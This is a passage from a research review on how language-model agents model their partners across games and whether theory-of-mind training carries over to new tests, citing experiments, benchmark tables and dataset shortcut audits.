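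The second condition is the most likely cause of the drop to 0.59. The researchers suggest instead that the profile itself was poor, because cooperation is harder to infer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But profiles from that game scored 0.78 when the agent used them in the same game, so they must have contained usable information. The agent seems to have had trouble applying that information to Stag Hunt. One published profile, of a competent but uncooperative Stag Hunt partner, shows how this could happen. The partner scores 1 for collaboration but 5 for trustworthiness, because it is selfish but not deceitful. A reader could use that profile to argue either that the partner will testify in the Prisoner's Dilemma or that it will keep quiet.

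If the third condition failed, the agent would judge its partner correctly but then make the wrong move. In the Stag Hunt, the agent without a profile judged competence well (0.85) but chose badly (0.20). It also judged cooperation poorly, so working out the response may not have been the only problem. The researchers could separate the causes by giving the agent a profile they wrote from the script's true settings. If the agent still judged the partner wrongly, it would be misreading the profile. If it judged the partner correctly but chose wrongly, it would be failing to work out the response. *Beyond Successful Play* made a similar substitution with true beliefs in hide-and-seek.

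The cross-game test also had no control that used the wrong partner's profile, so it does not show how much of the gain depends on having the right one. The evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and two similar games with two choices each, and the partner's traits were fixed.

The method's emphasis on lasting patterns became a drawback when the researchers changed the partner's traits halfway through a game. In the Stag Hunt, the agent with a profile then judged competence less accurately than the one without (0.59 against 0.71) and was slower to find the best action. In small tests with OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, there was little room for improvement in the party game Werewolf, where the villagers won 99 per cent of games without profiles and 97 per cent with them. Those tests did not carry a profile over to another task.

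### Profiles from less similar games

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (November 2026) tested larger changes of game. It used profiles of people to simulate how other people would play, so it tested whether a description of a population carries over, rather than a model of one partner. The games were repeated contributions to a common fund, three-way bargaining over chips, and a one-shot game in which each player requests a sum of money and earns a bonus if the request has a specified relation to the other player's.

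The score is 0 for an uninformed simulation and 100 for one that matches people as closely as a second sample of people would. Simulations of the common-fund game scored −1.0 without a profile and 65.5 with the best single-feature profile from the same kind of game. That profile recorded how sharply a person cuts contributions after others behave badly. Simulations given a profile from the money-request game scored −68.0, but profiles from the common-fund game improved simulations of the money-request game.

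A likely reason for the difference is that a single request reveals very little about a person, while several rounds of giving, withholding and sometimes talking reveal much more. Longer profiles did not solve the problem. The full profiles from both of the other games scored below zero on the common fund, and even within one kind of game, full profiles were not clearly better than a single well-chosen feature. An agent that saves everything it notices about a partner may therefore be no better prepared than one that saves one well-chosen feature.

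Agents have a similar difficulty with the rules of a game. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) gave agents games whose visible details changed every episode while the underlying rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini Flash models improved much more slowly than Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Past success could mislead an agent that remembered what had worked but not why. A partner profile that recorded "hunts hare" without the reason could easily mislead an agent in the same way.

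### Memory is necessary but does not make the profile right

A language model starts each session with no record of earlier ones unless a program supplies it. In *Readable Minds* (April 2026), Lin and Hou tested what such a record adds by having three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of poker per session. In some sessions the copies could write notes in a file and read them between hands, and in some they received advice on poker strategy. Lin and Hou ran five sessions for each of the four combinations of these conditions.

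Agents with a memory file progressed from labels such as "aggressive player" to predictions of what an opponent would do in a given situation, whether or not they had received strategy advice. Agents without a file scored zero in all ten sessions, but this is limited evidence because the scores were based on the files' contents, and these agents were forbidden to keep one. The agents' play gives some independent support. Those with memory followed a standard cautious strategy in 67 per cent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 per cent for agents with strategy advice but no memory, which is consistent with adjusting to particular opponents.

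But the notes were often wrong. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against how the opponents played, and 55.4 per cent pointed in the right direction, which is not clearly better than chance. Stronger labels did tend to go with more unusual opponents (correlation 0.36). All the players were copies of one language model, so there may have been little difference between them to find. The game and the opponents stayed the same throughout each session, so the experiment shows that an agent can build a partner model in a file, but not that the model would help with a different game or different opponents.

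The content of a profile also depends on which model writes it. In Werewolf, Abdurahman and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini agents scored 25.3 without profiles, 29.5 with profiles they wrote themselves, and 36.5 with profiles written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly everyone mildly positive ratings, while Qwen used the whole scale and so distinguished better between players.

Leaving the whole history in the context does not reliably replace a profile. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (June 2026) had pairs of models that can process images play a game of describing and identifying things, much like the one in which people shorten a long description to "martini". The models succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, but they used exhaustive descriptions and did not develop shorthand with their partner. People succeeded in nearly every round and needed fewer turns as they went on. Seeing more of the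 history can even make language models cooperate less, and *Coopshift* (October 2026) reports that the later stages of training amplify this "memory curse".

### Cooperating with an unfamiliar model

A profile is also of little use to an agent that lacks basic cooperation skills. *The Collaboration Gap*, published in November 2025, tested these skills in 32 models with a maze on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. Nobody told them how to describe the maze. Almost all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps.

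Many failures came from missing common ground. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. Neither noticed initially because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which read the same either way. How well two different models worked together could also depend on which spoke first. When o3 opened the conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair covered 77 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 62 per cent when GPT-4.1-mini opened. o3 usually began by defining a coordinate system, but when it spoke second it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style.

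A single opening message from o3 substantially helped two weaker models, even though o3 then left the conversation. o3 helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking before it joined. A saved note that a partner gives the row first might partly replace that opening message at the next meeting, but the experiments included no such notes.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* tested 19 of them in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When a teammate held the deciding fact without realising it mattered, the leading closed models passed 88 per cent of tests and open-weight models passed 30 per cent. When a teammate with a key fact had become upset and withdrawn, the leading models passed 45 per cent. Every model's overall score fell by between 20.2 and 46.6 points when a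 teammate caused a problem. Every test was a first meeting, so the results don't show whether a model would handle the same teammate better the second time.

### Knowing whom to ask

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (November 2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, did bring the same teammates back. Six copies of a model answered questions together, and each saw one passage of text. Two always received useful passages and the other four received distractions, but the agents were not told which were which. In each of three rounds, a separate program chose whose answer each agent would read, and the agent then revised its own. The program based these choices on a numerical record of how useful each teammate had been, so the partner model was a set of numbers instead of a written profile.

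After 40 questions, each team moved on to 40 new ones. Some teams kept their records, some started again, and some received records with the names shuffled, which is a version of the wrong-partner control. Teams that kept their records consulted the other well-informed agents more often than teams that started again, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma-4-31B. The program also chose better with the correct records than with shuffled ones for Qwen, but the difference was uncertain for Gemma. The shuffling was incomplete, because about a third of the well-informed agents' records were still assigned to a well-informed agent.

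Yet the final answers did not clearly improve. Their F1 score changed by an estimated −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and both 95 per cent intervals included zero. Asking the right teammate helps only if the agent then recognises and adopts the better answer, much as a correct trait profile helps only if the agent finds the right response.

The records described who had access to useful information, which depends on a teammate's role and can change suddenly. Chu and colleagues tested such a change with Qwen3.5-9B by giving the useful passages to two agents that had previously received distractions. The benefit of keeping the old records was 1.4 points lower than when the roles stayed the same, with an interval from 3.5 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The experiment was too small to show whether the outdated records did any harm.

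## Whether theory-of-mind training carries over to new tests

A language model needs some general ability to work out what others want and believe in order to write a trait profile of a partner or apply one in a new task. Researchers have tried to train this ability directly on thousands of short stories with questions about what the characters think. If the training works, the model should also do better on stories and questions unlike those it was trained on.

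### False beliefs and nested beliefs

Many of the stories follow a test that psychologists give to young children. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

That is a first-order question, about what one person believes. A second-order question is about what one person believes another person believes, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is. If Sally secretly watched through the window, she thinks it is in the box, but Anne still believes Sally thinks it is in the basket. Each additional person in the chain adds an order.

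A program can mark the answers, so researchers can train a model on them by reinforcement learning:

1. The model reads a story and a question and writes several replies, each with some reasoning and then an answer in a fixed format.
2. The program rewards each reply, for example with 0.1 points for using the format and 1 more for the right answer.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely.

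The program does not check the reasoning, so the training also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

### Large gains on familiar tests

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, one on each of three datasets and one on each combination of them. Hi-ToM contains stories that a script generates from templates, in which people move objects and leave rooms. FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave. ExploreToM contains false-belief stories designed to be difficult for language models.

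They kept three kinds of question out of training: fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, FANToM questions that require a list of everyone who knows something, and the whole of OpenToM, a dataset of longer stories written by a language model. The table shows the accuracy of four of the seven copies, and of the original model when told to reason step by step:

| Trained on | Hi-ToM, fourth order | FANToM, two choices | FANToM, lists | OpenToM |
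|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.2% | 27.0% | 43.0% | 59.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 94.2% | 18.5% | 45.8% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 30.8% | 91.5% | 40.9% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 22.5% | 14.5% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| All three | 90.8% | 92.0% | 41.8% | 59.4% |

All seven copies scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent on OpenToM. With about 600 questions, differences of two or three points from the original score of 59.2 could easily be due to chance. Even within FANToM, a model that had learned to choose between two answers was no better at making a list from the same conversations.

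Training on ExploreToM reduced the score on FANToM's two-choice questions from 27 to 14.5 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so even before training the model was systematically choosing the wrong answer, perhaps because it answered as if the characters knew everything in the text. The training may have strengthened that tendency rather than removed a skill.

### Why the harder questions became easier

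A model that works through a chain of beliefs one at a time has more chances to go wrong in a longer chain. If it got each belief right 73 per cent of the time, and mistakes never cancelled out, it would answer only 28 per cent of fourth-order questions correctly. Some of Sarangi and Salam's models showed the opposite pattern on Hi-ToM:

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
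|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Order 4 only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a shortcut that could produce such scores. If the question is where Anna thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the soup is, the shortcut is to answer with where the soup was when Anna left, without considering the other three people. This rule gives the right answer to 95 per cent of Hi-ToM questions, and to 99 per cent of the third- and fourth-order questions.

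An audit of Hi-ToM in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why deeper questions can be easier. In 67 per cent of second-order questions and 85 per cent of fourth-order ones, the answer is either the same as for a shorter chain of beliefs or the object's real location. Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions depend on four separate events, one for each belief.

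These results don't prove which rule the trained models used. The rule about the first person's exit should also work for many first-order questions, but the model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35 per cent on first-order ones, so it may have learned a different rule. It had clearly not learned to build long chains of beliefs from simple ones.

### How far the two training studies conflict

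Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, reported that reinforcement learning taught models of this size to track beliefs in a way that transfers. They trained on 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions up to the third order and 1,200 ExploreToM questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Sarangi and Salam also used, were:

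| Test | Relation to the training stories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, fourth order | Same generator, longer chains | 28.8% | 82.8% |
| Hi-ToM, all orders | Same generator | 52.2% | 83.3% |
| ExploreToM | Same dataset | 59.4% | 91.7% |
| ExploreToM, retold | Same kind of plot in fuller prose | 45.4% | 74.8% |
| ToMi | Different generator, similar stories | 54.7% | 74.0% |

Only ToMi comes from outside the training datasets, and its stories are also about people who enter and leave rooms while somebody moves an object. Zhong and colleagues found that 75 per cent of ToMi's questions can be answered without considering beliefs, using two rules. The rules are to name the object's last container when the question includes "really" or "now", and its first container when the question is about the beginning.

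The two sets of scores therefore hardly conflict. Both teams found large gains on longer chains from the generator used in training, much as the ToMnet worked on new mazes from its training generator. Sarangi and Salam found no gain on OpenToM, and Lu and colleagues did not test on anything as different from their training stories.

The teams disagree more about what the models learned. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning that a long-context version of the 7-billion-parameter model had written for fourth-order questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5 to 91.8 per cent, and was still 77.3 per cent when they removed the reasoning's final sentence. This suggests that the reasoning contained something useful, though the answer may also have appeared earlier in it.

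Other results suggest that the questions do not require theory-of-mind reasoning. The score of a model with only half a billion parameters rose from 23.8 to 85.8 per cent on fourth-order questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies became 88 per cent shorter while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the models to give the right answer without any reasoning, often worked as well as or better than reinforcement learning.

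### Training on questions without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues suspected the training data was the cause. To audit a dataset, they asked a language model to suggest shortcuts, turned each one into a small program and tested it on other questions from the dataset. They flagged the dataset if a shortcut beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as the length of an option predicted the answer too well. Of eight datasets, they flagged Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi, which include all the training data used in the two earlier studies.

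They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and a version that can process images on datasets that had passed. These included OpenToM, the conversations in ToMATO, and MMToM, which combines text with videos of people in a home. The table compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on answers alone:

| What changed after training | Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
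| First-order to second-order questions | OpenToM | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| First-order to second-order questions | ToMATO | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| An apartment to five other settings | MMToM | 47.8% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| OpenToM to another dataset | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM to another dataset | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The published average for fine-tuning across the five MMToM settings, which include ancient Egypt and outer space, is 69.0, but the scores for the individual settings average 67.0.

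In the first three rows, the training and test questions come from the same dataset. The last two rows are closer to Sarangi and Salam's test, and their gains are smaller. Training on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points, whereas training on ToMATO itself raised it by about 22. The gain on ExploreToM was 9 points, but that is one of the datasets with shortcuts. So better training data seems to help some of the skill carry over, but most of the improvement still depends on practising the same kind of question.

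Zhong and colleagues also changed small details in stories so that the right answer reversed, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 89.1 to 81.2 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning and from 83.1 to 66.0 per cent for the fine-tuned model. The smaller drop suggests that the model trained by reinforcement learning relied more on the relevant facts. They could not test chains beyond the second order, because every dataset they knew of with longer chains had serious shortcuts.

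### Learning from actions instead of answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained models to infer what people want without giving them any correct answers. The model sees what a person has done so far and proposes several possible goals *m*, each with a probability *q*. A planner or a second language model then estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal. The reward is

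*R* = Σ *q*ᵢ [log *P*(actions | *m*ᵢ) + log *P*(*m*ᵢ)] − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

*P*(*m*ᵢ) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, and the last term rewards the model for spreading its belief over several goals. Suppose two goals were equally plausible, and the actions have probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Complete confidence in the first goal and an even split both give a reward of −0.92. The highest reward, −0.69, comes from a belief of 80 per cent in the first goal, which is what Bayes' rule gives. The model therefore learns to imitate inverse planning, but after training it can infer goals without running a planner.

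In a simulated home, a helper used the model's guesses to fetch things for someone who was setting a table, filling a fridge, preparing food or loading a dishwasher. The researchers trained in five apartments and tested in one of those and one new one. This is evidence that the skill can carry over to a new layout. The study didn't test whether it carries over to new kinds of task, because the same four kinds appeared in training and testing.

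The trained model also helped real people, although it had learned from simulated ones. Twelve students did four household tasks each. They were 19.7 per cent faster with a trained Qwen3-4B model guiding the helper than without help, but only 2.6 per cent faster when the same model had not been trained.

### Better answers and better cooperation

MindZero's results also show how loosely answers and help can be related. The table gives accuracy on MMToM questions and the increase in speed for a simulated person:

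| Model | Correct answers | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 77.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 72.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no extra training | 67.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 65.0% | 9.4% |

The model that was best at answering questions gave the least help. It had needed extra training to propose goals in the right format, and the researchers think it picked up bad guesses from the examples. They also trained separately for questions and for helping, so the table does not show whether training on one improves the other. In a simpler grid game, Gemini 3 Flash answered 68 per cent of questions correctly but did not speed the person up, because its guess about the goal kept changing and so the helper kept changing direction.

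*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same household tasks to test how well agents cooperated and how well they answered questions about what another agent knew. The agents had different information and could send only a few messages while working towards a shared result, and they answered the questions afterwards. On the hard tasks, seven models answered 45.0 per cent of the questions correctly on average, but no model completed the same task in all three attempts. Single attempts succeeded 3.3 to 8.3 per cent of the time.

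The researchers generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that models had failed to complete, which favours tasks with low completion rates and so exaggerates this gap. On the standard tasks, Gemini Flash completed 42.5 per cent but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet to use but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

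Other experiments also separate answering from acting:

- **Causing beliefs.** Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models make characters believe things by moving people and objects between rooms. On false beliefs, GPT-5 did about equally well at this and at answering matching questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act. The characters only watched, so this was not teamwork.
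- **Adapting to a partner.** Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, describe a trained model that adapted to its partners better than it predicted them, as in the hide-and-seek experiments.
- **Following instructions to consider beliefs.** Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, told small models that process images to consider what another agent believed while guiding it to a reward or misleading it. This made no reliable difference to their behaviour.

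None of these researchers trained a model on belief questions and then measured whether it had become a better teammate.

### Newer and larger models

All the trained models in this section have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results do not show how similar training would affect current frontier models, which already do much better on simple false-belief stories. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 predicted with near certainty that a character would look where the character had left an object, even though GPT-5 had information about where it really was. GPT-4o was much less consistent. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the classic stories and their answers are widely available online, so models have probably been trained on them.

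You et al. wrote new stories in which each belief in the chain depends on a different event. When four recent models answered without being told to reason first, their average accuracy fell from 73.5 per cent on first-order questions to 20.0 per cent on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0 to 32.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 from 69.5 to 16.0 per cent. Asking GPT-6 Sol to reason step by step raised its fourth-order score on the narrative versions to only 42 per cent. People also struggled, answering 33.3 per cent of questions correctly across all orders, though they could not reread the stories.

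The models did much better when they only had to record who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from those records. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on fifth-order questions rose from 44 to 90 per cent, so it could usually follow who had seen what and had made most of its mistakes when combining those facts.
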